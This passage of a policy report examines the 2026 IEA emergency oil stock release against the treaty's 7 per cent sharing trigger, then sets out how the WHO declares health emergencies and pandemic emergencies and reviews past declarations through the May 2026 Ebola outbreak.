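The pledges listed by the IEA (2026) add up to 426 million barrels, slightly more than the agreed total. The United States pledged 172.2 million and Japan 79.8 million. About 28 million of the pledged barrels were extra production, nearly all of it Canadian, rather than oil from stocks. The American figure is so large because contributions are supposed to be proportionate to each member's share of the group's oil consumption.

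Releases reached 2.5 million barrels a day in May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). Flows through the strait averaged only 2.7 million barrels a day from March to May, about 17 million below normal. The release therefore replaced roughly a seventh of the missing flow. Countries outside the agreement made much of the rest of the adjustment. China cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May, nearly twice the IEA's release, partly because it had built large stocks before the war. Saudi Arabia raised its exports through a Red Sea port from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day.

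An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June let more tankers through, but fighting resumed in July. By early October members had released 325 million barrels, well short of what they had pledged nearly seven months earlier. Diesel prices had meanwhile reached record highs in many markets.

On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude oil and diesel. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that this followed a warning from President Trump that he might ban American diesel exports if the others didn't put more diesel on the market. Hürriyet Daily News noted that the G7 did not make clear whether its pledge included the unfinished part of the March release. Euronews' *G7’s 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) linked the pledge to that release, and some governments doubted that all of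 the oil was additional.

On 7 October the IEA's members backed completing the March release as soon as possible, with diesel first. A week later, Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reported that members had released about 330 million barrels, an average of about 1.5 million a day since the March decision, and that roughly another 100 million would follow promptly.

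Members therefore took 11 days to agree to act, and more than seven months to carry out the agreement. Some of the delay may have been sensible, since a government that releases its oil in the spring has less for the autumn. But the 1991 plan set a daily amount for each country and took effect within 15 days, whereas the 2026 agreement set neither a daily rate nor a shared start date.

### Did the loss in 2026 meet the treaty's test?

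Lantzke's letter lists a war that blocks tankers as one reason to activate the system. It is harder to say whether the loss was large enough, because the treaty measures the group's supply rather than the world's.

Soon after the stock release, the IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) described the disruption as larger than the one in 1973 and estimated that Gulf producers had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day. Ten million barrels is about 9.5 per cent of the roughly 105 million the world consumes each day. If the group's loss was proportional, which is the Secretariat's fallback assumption, it was well above the 7 per cent threshold.

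But the world had more oil than it needed before the war. In February the IEA expected supply to exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026. If the group's share of that surplus counts as supply that it would have received, the calculation changes:

- Expected supply before the war was 105 + 3.7 = 108.7 million barrels a day.
- After a loss of 10 million, supply is 98.7 million.
- That is 6 per cent below normal consumption of 105 million, so the condition fails.

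Even then, a loss of a little over 11 million barrels a day would have been enough. Expected losses count too, and in March the IEA thought losses would grow unless shipping resumed quickly. China had also been putting a lot of the surplus into storage, where IEA members couldn't count on getting it.

However, about 80 per cent of the oil that passed through the strait in 2025 went to Asia, according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Japan and South Korea are members, but China and India aren't, so the group's direct loss was smaller than the world's. The United States, whose production counts towards the group's supply, also increased its output. But Asian refiners who lost Gulf oil sought the same replacement cargoes as everyone else, which is the reason for assuming a proportional loss.

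The expected loss in March probably met the group test before any stock release, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure. The single-country test looks easier to meet. Japan and South Korea buy most of their crude oil from the Gulf, and either could plausibly have expected to lose more than 7 per cent of its supply.

There appears to be no public record of whether the Secretariat made a finding. The IEA's announcement of 11 March and its later updates on the stock release mention neither a finding nor the 7 per cent test. No compulsory demand cuts followed. *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* instead suggested ten voluntary ways for governments, businesses and households to save oil.

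The Secretariat may have done the calculation and found that the loss fell short. It may have counted the stock release as supply, as the 1995 policy seems to allow. If members consume about 45 million barrels a day, the 2.5 million a day they released in May was over 5 per cent of consumption, enough to reduce a loss of 9.5 per cent to about 4. Or the Secretariat may never have done the calculation. These possibilities have quite different implications for how well the trigger works, but an outsider can't tell which is true. The treaty doesn't require the calculation to be published whenever a large disruption occurs, though this would take very little effort.

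### What did the releases do to prices?

Governments and markets judge stock releases largely by their effect on prices, whatever the IEA's policy on prices. The evidence on that effect is weak. Most of the favourable assessments come from the IEA itself, and it is hard to separate the effect of a release from everything else that moves prices during a war.

After the 1980 measures, prices eased and the crisis was over by early 1981. In a 1982 study quoted in the IEA's history, Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave thought oil companies would probably have run down their stocks anyway, because business was slack and interest rates made storage expensive. But they also thought governments had helped, particularly by signalling that they would let companies use their compulsory stocks.

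Prices fell after the 1991 release, but the fighting had also begun to go well for the coalition within hours. An IEA expert group judged the military advantage decisive and credited the contingency plan with a "significant calming effect". Buyers took only about half of the oil that the United States and Germany offered. Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, argued that the offer mattered more than the deliveries because it reassured traders that they could get oil. He may well be right, but buyers would also have left much of the oil unsold if the market had never needed it.

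The 2026 release gives little support to the idea that an announcement is enough. Crude prices rebounded on the day because, according to investingLive's *IEA officially recommends the release of strategic reserves 400 million barrels* (2026), even 100 million barrels in a month would supply only 3.3 million a day, against an estimated disruption of 20 million. 2 News' *Oil Prices* reported that Birol, speaking the following week, called the release a "buffer for now" and said it had helped to restrain the price rise. In early April, North Sea Dated, a leading benchmark for physical crude, reached a record $144 a barrel, more than double its pre-war level.

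Prices fell back in late May and early June, which the IEA attributes to stock releases, weak demand and the interim agreement between the United States and Iran. Prices rose again in July when the fighting resumed, although members were still releasing oil. This suggests that traffic through the strait affected prices more than the stock releases did.

The release must still have made some difference, because it added 2.5 million barrels a day to a market that was very short of oil. Prices could have gone well above $144 without it. But nobody can observe what prices would have been, and the record doesn't support any particular estimate of how much the release saved consumers.

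### Has the trigger failed?

There is a lot of evidence that members have avoided the trigger. They gave Sweden's request too little support in 1979, and the next year they took measures partly to prevent another one. They narrowed the qualifying cases by letter, then adopted a policy of trying other measures first even when the shortfall exceeds 7 per cent. In 2026, during what the IEA called the largest supply disruption in history, it didn't mention the 7 per cent test in its public statements on the stock release.

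The case for the trigger is that it made members prepare. On 1 August 1990, the day before Iraq invaded Kuwait, industrial countries held stocks equal to about 150 days of net imports. Europe had entered the 1973 crisis with about 70 days' supply. The IEA could also start collecting detailed data from companies a week after the invasion, using a system designed for oil sharing. American oil companies needed protection from competition law before they could share confidential information. A 1975 statute already provided for it, and the US government gave its approval eight days after the IEA asked. In March 2026 members had more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stockpiles, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation.

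However, members had the oil mainly because they were required to hold stocks, and a treaty could require 90 days of stocks without a 7 per cent rule. The data system and the legal exemptions depended more on the trigger, because governments needed them to make oil sharing work.

The trigger may also have made members more willing to agree on milder measures, because they knew the alternative was oil sharing. The ministers' statement of December 1980 is direct evidence of this, but it is a single statement, and no comparable evidence has emerged from the later actions.

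The members' unanimous agreement in 11 days seriously challenges the lesson that the founders drew from 1973. They could agree this quickly partly because the action was easier than oil sharing. In a collective action, each country puts its own oil on the market at a pace it chooses. Oil sharing would require some countries to give up oil that their own consumers want, and to cut demand by a fixed amount. Sweden is the only member known to have formally asked for oil sharing, and the Board turned to voluntary measures instead.

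The threat of an American diesel export ban in October 2026 led to a dispute of this harder kind. A collective action does not give importing members the kind of supply rights they would have under the Emergency Sharing System, so the other G7 countries had to bargain with the United States when diesel was already at record prices.

Collective action also depends on having stocks to release. In October 2026 members still held about 1.1 billion barrels of public emergency stocks, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports a federal watchdog's warning that the reserve of the United States, the largest contributor, was ageing and shrinking and had no target size. If a second disruption came before members had refilled their stocks, they would have much less oil to release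 by agreement. They might then have to decide whether to share what was left, a decision the 7 per cent trigger was meant to make automatic.

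## How does the WHO declare an international health emergency, and what does that change?

The WHO's emergency rule is almost the reverse of the IEA's. It has no numerical threshold, and the Director-General can declare an emergency without a vote. But a declaration obliges governments to do very little, which is probably why they were willing to leave the decision to one person. In 2024, governments added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, and they are still arguing about what duties it should bring.

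### From outbreak to notification

The International Health Regulations, which cover 196 states, set the rules for declaring an international health emergency. WHO sent governments the current text with its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

Suppose doctors in a port city see a dozen cases of severe pneumonia that no test can explain, and two of the patients are nurses. The report goes up to the national authorities, who should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. Annex 2 of the regulations gives them four questions:

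1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The pneumonia cluster qualifies on the first two questions. The annex's guidance lists cases among health staff as a sign of serious impact, and an unknown cause as a sign that an event is unusual.

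States must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza, without going through the four questions. For some other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, they must always answer the questions. The 2024 amendments also singled out clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

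The threshold for notification is low. According to the guidance, a query from foreign officials or the international media is enough to answer yes to the fourth question. A state that followed this literally would have to report any unusual event that a foreign journalist had asked about. The guidance isn't binding, but a low threshold makes sense at this stage. If the event turns out to be minor, the WHO has lost only a little staff time, and under the cost-loss rule an action that takes so few resources is worth taking even when an emergency is unlikely.

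Reporting may harm the state much more than it harms the WHO, because neighbouring countries may turn away the state's travellers and exports. The regulations' confidentiality rules are meant to reduce this harm. The WHO must not make a state's report generally available to other governments until it has declared an emergency or another condition is met, such as confirmed international spread.

### When a government stays silent

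The WHO can use reports from sources other than the government concerned, but it must ask that government to verify them before acting on them. The government then has 24 hours to reply and provide whatever information it has. Other states also have a duty to report. If a traveller from the port city falls ill abroad, the country where that happens should tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

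When a government turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, the WHO "should" tell other states what it knows if the risk is large enough. Before the 2024 amendments, the word was "may". Both versions give the WHO much more freedom to share information than it had during SARS, when it needed the government's consent.

The WHO can offer to support an on-site investigation, but it still has no right to conduct one if the state refuses. So it may learn fairly quickly that something is wrong in the port city, but depend on the local authorities for the case counts and laboratory results that would show how bad it is. The regulations set no penalty for a state that hides an outbreak. The 2024 amendments created a committee to help states carry out their duties, and its terms describe it as "non-punitive".

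### What counts as an emergency?

Article 1 of the regulations defines a PHEIC as "an extraordinary event which is determined" to meet two conditions. The event must pose a public health risk to other countries because disease could spread across borders, and it must "potentially require" countries to coordinate their response.

Most of the key words in this definition need judgement. The regulations define a public health risk as a likelihood of an event that may harm people's health, but don't say how likely it has to be. "Potentially" weakens the second condition so much that nearly any outbreak near a border could satisfy it. Only the requirement that the event be "extraordinary" excludes ordinary outbreaks, and the regulations don't define that word. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General called the outbreak extraordinary partly because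 it was unclear how many people had the virus and there was no approved vaccine or treatment. A shortage of information can therefore count in favour of declaring an emergency, whereas the IEA's Secretariat needs an estimated oil supply loss of at least 7 per cent.

Article 12 lists what the Director-General must consider: information from the affected state, the four questions of Annex 2, the advice of an expert committee, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic. It doesn't specify how to weigh these factors, or whether the risk of interference with traffic should count for or against a declaration. A high risk of travel bans could be a reason to declare an emergency and coordinate the response, or to hold back because the declaration might trigger the bans.

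The phrase "which is determined" means that an outbreak becomes a PHEIC only when the Director-General decides that it is one. The IEA's trigger depends instead on a quantity of missing oil, so an outsider with the right data could check whether the Secretariat was correct. This discretion lets the WHO respond to diseases that nobody had thought of when the rules were written, but critics have no fixed standard for showing that a decision was wrong.

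### Who decides, and how fast?

The Director-General first consults the affected state. If they agree there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare it at once and ask the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what to recommend. In May 2026 the Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola before the committee had met.

If the Director-General and the affected state can't agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the committee gives its view and the Director-General makes the final decision. The state can slow a declaration but not prevent it, because it may present its case but can't ask for the meeting to be postponed.

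The committee only advises the Director-General, who chooses its members, mostly from a standing roster of experts. They should include at least one person nominated by an affected state. When the Director-General declares an emergency, the WHO must send governments the committee's membership and views and later publish them, which is more open than the IEA was in 2026.

The regulations set these time limits:

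| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| National authorities assess an urgent report | 48 hours |
| The state notifies the WHO | 24 hours after the assessment |
| A state replies to a WHO query about an unofficial report | 24 hours |
| The Director-General and the affected state try to agree | 48 hours |
| The Emergency Committee meets | No limit |
| The Director-General decides | No limit |

The health regulations set deadlines for the earlier steps but not for the most important one, the decision to declare an emergency. Unless the WHO declares one, there is officially no emergency, and other governments have no quick way to force a decision. A government in dispute with the WHO has to go to the World Health Assembly, where all member states normally meet once a year. In the IEA, by contrast, a member can take its case to the Governing Board if the Secretariat makes no finding.

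### What a declaration changes in law

Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. These can advise anything from no special measures to medical examinations, quarantine or refusing entry to travellers. The regulations define them as "non-binding advice".

The WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. They also may not continue past the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. Because the Assembly normally meets in May, the maximum duration depends on when the declaration is made. Recommendations for an emergency declared in April 2026 would have to end in May 2027, about 13 months later, while those for one declared in June 2026 could last until May 2028. In practice the limit is looser than the rule suggests, since the WHO kept renewing its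 polio recommendations for more than a decade after 2014.

The PHEIC itself has no expiry date. It ends when the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the Emergency Committee, decides that the event no longer fits the definition. An affected state can propose ending the PHEIC but can't insist on it.

The regulations don't require a government to explain why it ignores the recommendations. But a government that goes further than they advise and significantly interferes with traffic, generally by turning away travellers or goods or delaying them for more than 24 hours, must inform the WHO within 48 hours, give its health reasons and review the measure within three months. These duties apply whether or not there is a PHEIC. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider the measure but can't order it to.

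Most of the binding duties that a declaration creates fall on the WHO. Under the 2024 amendments, it must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other health products during a PHEIC, and publish assessments of what countries need and what is available. It must also share the technical file on a product within 30 days of a country's request, if the manufacturer consents. Governments agree to help each other and to encourage companies, which have no duties themselves, to make access fairer, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

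The WHO's trigger is easier to use than the IEA's, largely because a WHO declaration leaves the response up to governments. The IEA's trigger makes oil sharing compulsory, which imposes much more on governments, so they added safeguards to it.

### What a declaration changes in practice

A declaration's practical effects depend on how others react. It doesn't automatically release money to the affected countries, because the regulations have no emergency fund tied to it. But it can help raise money by giving donors an authoritative statement that the outbreak is serious and threatens other countries. It also strengthens health ministers' case when they ask their own governments for staff and funds.

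Medical products can also become available sooner. Through its Emergency Use Listing procedure, the WHO assesses vaccines, tests and treatments that don't yet have full approval, and countries without large regulators can rely on the results. When the WHO declared the Ebola emergency in 2026, it called for clinical trials and asked countries at risk to put approvals for experimental treatments in place as an immediate priority.

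But attention has a downside for the country where the outbreak began, because other states may close their borders to it. In the same statement, the WHO told them not to, saying that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings and obstruct the response. The WHO has no power to stop them, however. A state that expects bans instead of help has a reason to delay its first report, on which the whole system depends.

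### The pandemic emergency

COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in these rules. Governments then began to amend the regulations and, at the same time, to write a new pandemic treaty (Berman, 2024, *The New IHR Amendments 2024*). They adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024.

The main change to the trigger was the addition of a second level. A PHEIC can be a regional outbreak or a disease that has stopped the world economy, and the label is the same for both. The Director-General called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, but the word had no legal effect under the regulations. *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025), a digest from the American pathologists' society ASCP, quotes a Reuters report that described the new category as one for the most globally threatening health crises.

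A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely "to and within multiple States", or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of those states' health systems to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including to international traffic and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
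- It requires "rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action", involving the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill. But all four conditions must hold, and the regulations don't define "high risk" with a number. The fourth is partly circular, because an event meets it by needing the kind of response that the higher level is meant to bring about.

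Whenever the Director-General declares a PHEIC, Article 12 now requires a decision on whether it is also a pandemic emergency. In May 2026, the Director-General decided that Ebola was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

Declaring a pandemic emergency would have changed almost nothing under the regulations. They nearly always mention the two levels together, as a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency", and attach the same non-binding recommendations and the same WHO duties to both. The higher level therefore sends a stronger signal but carries no stronger obligations, which are supposed to come from the new treaty.

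### Which states rejected the amendments?

Any state that did nothing by 19 July 2025 accepted the amendments by default, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, reported that a few other countries had also opted out. Italy was one of them. Four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments in 2022 had until March 2026 to opt out.

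The Director-General can still declare a pandemic emergency if a state rejects the amendments. The state also avoids little by rejecting them, because the obligations they impose are weak. The American rejection matters more as a sign of how the United States might treat the new treaty, because many of the companies that would have to supply vaccines and medicines are American.

### What the Pandemic Agreement would add

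The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under its most important emergency obligation, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic emergency, for distribution according to risk and need, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Article 12 treats the 20 per cent as a target and requires at least 10 per cent as a donation, with the rest reserved for the WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to supply 10 million, at least 5 million of them free.

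This fixed share was one of the developing countries' key requests, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) from Geneva's Graduate Institute. It would make the declaration of a pandemic emergency a trigger with compulsory consequences, at least for companies that had signed contracts with the WHO. One official's decision would redirect a large part of their output without a further vote by governments.

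The decision would then be harder. Companies and rich countries that wanted the first doses would have a reason to argue that one of the four conditions hadn't been met, and countries relying on the WHO's share would have a reason to argue that all four had. The definition is vague enough to support either argument.

The duty to supply a fifth of current production also has limits. Companies have nothing to supply until a product exists, so for a new disease the first delivery could come many months after the declaration. A contract between the WHO and a company also wouldn't by itself stop the company's government from banning exports, as President Trump threatened to do with diesel in 2026.

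The agreement's other emergency duties are weaker. Governments promise to make it easier for health workers to get priority access to medical products during a pandemic emergency, and to promote clinical trials during any PHEIC (WHO, 2025). They would also "endeavour" to let their regulators rely on assessments made elsewhere. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "within means and resources" qualify many of these promises. The magazine Third World Resurgence criticises the agreement for relying heavily on voluntary commitments outside the annex, which governments have yet to finish.

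### The unfinished annex

That annex would set up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, in return, get a share of the products companies develop from them. States can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Unlike the amendments, the agreement doesn't bind states that do nothing.

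Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them until May 2027. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing designs. Under the African countries' plan, the countries that find a pathogen would keep control of samples and raw data, and users would take on binding obligations early. The European Union's plan would link existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with more flexible terms of access.

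The hardest question is when companies' obligations should begin. In December 2025, more than 80 states, most of them developing countries, proposed standard contracts that would make access to pathogens conditional on enforceable benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that contracts covering the earliest research could slow it down, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere. A company can't reasonably promise a share of a vaccine it may never make, but a country has little bargaining power once it has handed over its samples.

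When talks resumed in September, nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening wanted binding contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). That round ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the draft under negotiation would define a pathogen with pandemic potential partly by its potential to cause a pandemic emergency. The definition of a pandemic emergency would therefore help determine which samples countries share even when no one has declared an emergency.

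*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported in November that Pakistan, speaking for its region, had argued that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return. This is the same problem as with reporting, because supplies promised at the end of the process could encourage countries to provide information at the start, but only if they believe the promise.

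The November round also ended without a finished annex. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, governments repeated their aim of finishing it in time for the May 2027 Assembly. Governments will have no duty to follow the agreement until it takes effect, even if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency before then. The Assembly has only urged them to follow it voluntarily.

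## How well have the WHO's emergency declarations worked?

The WHO has declared nine international health emergencies since 2009. Some declarations came months late, and many governments ignored the travel advice that came with them. The Ebola declaration of May 2026 came only 12 days after the first alert, yet the outbreak has become the second largest Ebola outbreak on record. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the WHO acted in time, whether states followed its advice, and whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

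### The nine declarations

| Emergency | First alert | Declared | Known cases and deaths at that point | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | Fewer than 30 confirmed cases, about 60 suspected deaths | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | None (long-standing disease) | 5 May 2014 | About 70 cases that year | Still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | About 1,700 cases, 930 deaths | 29 March 2016 |
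| Zika virus and birth defects | October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | Over 4,000 suspected birth defects in Brazil | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 cases, nearly 1,700 deaths | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 cases, 170 deaths | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide | May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | About 16,000 cases, 5 deaths | 11 May 2023 |
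| Mpox, new strain in central Africa | Late 2023 | 14 August 2024 | Over 15,000 cases and 500 deaths in Congo that year | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected cases, 80 suspected deaths | Still in force |

("Congo" here means the Democratic Republic of the Congo.) Some of these counts include suspected cases and others don't, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, it is hard to find a consistent threshold in them. The WHO declared an emergency over a new flu in 2009 after fewer than 30 confirmed cases, but didn't declare one over Ebola in 2019 until there had been about 2,500 cases.

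### H1N1 and the charge of a false alarm

In April 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. The first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The Director-General declared an emergency the same day.

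The 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out milder than many experts had feared. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The critics mostly objected to a decision the WHO made after the emergency declaration. In June 2009 it moved to the top phase of a separate pandemic scale, which triggered several governments' contracts to buy vaccine.

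Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from H1N1, and a 2012 estimate led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the true number in the first year at roughly 150,000 to 575,000. When the WHO declared the emergency, nobody yet knew what share of infections would be fatal. The declaration cost little, so under the cost-loss rule even a modest chance of a severe pandemic justified it.

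The vaccine orders cost far more and should have had a higher threshold. Governments had tied them to the top phase, which depended on how far the virus had spread but not on how severe it was, and they needed to know both.

### Late declarations

The West African Ebola outbreak came to international attention in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said it was out of control, but the WHO didn't convene an Emergency Committee until August. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails from June in which senior WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. An independent panel commissioned by the WHO called the delay unjustifiable. About 94 per cent of the epidemic's 28,600 cases came after the declaration, so earlier help could have made a large difference.

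In the outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, the committee met early enough but advised against a declaration three times. At the third meeting, in June 2019, it accepted that cases in Uganda amounted to international spread and called the outbreak extraordinary, but said that formal recommendations wouldn't improve the response. A month later, after a case in Goma, a city of two million people, it advised in favor of a declaration. Members also said that the world needed to take notice.

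The committee had in effect added its own condition, that a declaration must do some good. The condition is sensible, and a decision-maker using the cost-loss rule would have to apply it. But the definition of a PHEIC doesn't include it, so governments reading the regulations could not have predicted the committee's decision.

The COVID-19 committee had 15 members (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). When it first met, on 22 and 23 January 2020, it knew that the virus was spreading between people, but it was divided and advised against declaring an emergency yet. It met again on 30 January and agreed that there was an emergency. Confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to 7,800 in that week, partly because China was testing more people.

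The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the COVID-19 crisis for the WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. But that week probably doesn't explain much of what followed, because most governments did little with the warning once they had it. The panel also described February 2020, the month after the declaration, as lost.

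The committee complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. Only one level was available, so members who thought the outbreak was serious but not yet an emergency had no lower level to recommend. The new pandemic emergency level doesn't solve this problem, because it is higher than a PHEIC.

### Acting without the committee's agreement

In May 2022, mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, began spreading in many countries that had never had an outbreak of it. In June, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again in July, nine members were against a declaration and six were in favour. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway.

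Both sides had reasonable arguments. The disease was spreading quickly through a new route, mainly sex between men, but there had been few severe cases. Cases fell over the following months, but in Europe they had peaked at around the time of the declaration, so the declaration can't explain the turning point there. Vaccination and changes in behaviour that had already begun are more likely causes.

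Africa has since gained its own declared trigger. In August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a continental mpox emergency one day before the WHO declared a global one. Fifteen of the 20 members of an expert group took part in Africa CDC's decision. *From PHEIC to PHECs* points out that the agency disclosed neither how the group weighed its many criteria, which included political considerations, nor whether it decided by majority or consensus. A second organisation that can declare an emergency gives some protection if the WHO fails to declare one, but Africa CDC has much the same problem as the WHO of not explaining its decisions.

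### An emergency since 2014

The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 because the wild virus was spreading across borders again. The emergency is still in force more than 12 years later. Known cases of wild polio fell from 359 in 2014 to 6 in 2021, then rose to 99 in 2024.

It is hard to see how an event can remain extraordinary for so long. Supporters of keeping the emergency can argue that ending it would suggest that eradication no longer mattered, and that the advice on vaccinating travellers from infected countries would lapse. But the regulations also provide for standing recommendations on long-term risks, which the WHO issued for COVID-19 and mpox after ending those emergencies. The polio case is a mild example of emergency powers outlasting an emergency, since the only power involved is to give advice.

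### How consistently have committees applied the definition?

Hemmat et al. (2025), in BMC Public Health, analysed 101 statements that the WHO's Emergency Committees published between April 2009 and November 2023. They came from ten committees, seven of which dealt with events that became PHEICs. One researcher read and coded each statement by hand, without a preset list of categories, and the team then agreed on the common themes.

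Researchers found that committees had applied the definition of an emergency inconsistently. The H1N1 committee didn't describe the outbreak as extraordinary when it advised a declaration, but later advised ending the emergency because the event was no longer extraordinary. One reason for not declaring an emergency over MERS, a respiratory disease that spread mainly in the Middle East, was that nobody had established that it passed between people. The COVID-19 committee had evidence of spread between people at its first meeting, but didn't advise a declaration then. It advised ending the emergency in 2023 because COVID-19 was no longer "unusual or unexpected", a phrase from the questions states use to decide whether to report an outbreak.

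Committees also relied on considerations that are not in the definition. Like the Congo Ebola committee in 2019, the COVID-19 committee wanted to keep the world's attention on the disease, and it gave this as a reason for prolonging the emergency.

The WHO's explanations have become fuller, with statements averaging 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three parts of the definition in detail, but there was no similar discussion when that emergency ended. Hemmat et al. recommend a standard interpretation of the definition and warn that, without one, the new pandemic emergency level will make the existing confusion worse.

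The study used only published statements, so it can't show whether the committees' reasoning was inconsistent or the records were incomplete. A committee may have discussed all three conditions in 2009 but published only 200 words about the discussion. Diseases also differ, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be good judgement about different facts. But governments that weren't in the meetings have only the statements to go on, so even a well-reasoned decision is hard for them to predict or challenge if the reasons weren't recorded.

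### The Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026

The first known suspected case was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April 2026 in Ituri, a province in eastern Congo with long-running armed conflict. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area of the province, where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in the provincial capital tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola kit, and none tested positive, according to WHO (2026).

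That kit cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the rare species of Ebola virus that caused the outbreak. The national laboratory identified the virus on 15 May, three weeks after the health worker fell ill. Uganda confirmed a case the same day in a man who had come from Congo and had died in hospital on 14 May.

Tedros declared an emergency early on 17 May, after consulting both countries' health ministers. Congo then had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had two confirmed cases. The confirmed numbers were tiny, but WHO had good reasons to think that the outbreak was much larger:

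- Eight of the first 13 samples that the national laboratory tested were positive. When most tests come back positive, there are usually many infected people whom nobody has tested.
- The two patients in Uganda had both travelled from Congo but had no apparent link to each other. Only a small share of infected people travel abroad, so two unconnected cases in Kampala pointed to a lot of undetected infection in Congo.
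- Health workers were dying, which suggested that the virus was spreading inside clinics.

Tedros noted that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, and cited the need for urgent action (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the event was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. The formal recommendations followed on 22 May. Until then, governments had the provisional advice published with the declaration.

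Declaring the emergency without waiting for the committee saved only two days, which matters little when the virus had already been spreading unnoticed for at least three weeks. The precedent matters more, because the delays in 2019, 2020 and 2022 came from committees that met and advised against a declaration. If the Director-General declares first, it is much harder for a committee to cause such a delay, since it would have to publicly ask for a reversal. Declaring first also removes a check against false alarms, and the regulations provide little to replace it.

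At about the same time, the WHO chose not to declare an emergency over an outbreak of hantavirus on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which had caused 11 cases and three deaths by 13 May. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares this outbreak with the Ebola outbreak. The early death rates were similar, at 27 per cent for hantavirus and 33 per cent for Ebola. But hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents, seldom passes from person to person and has never caused a large epidemic. Ebola had already crossed a border, and fighting in the region makes it hard to trace patients' contacts.

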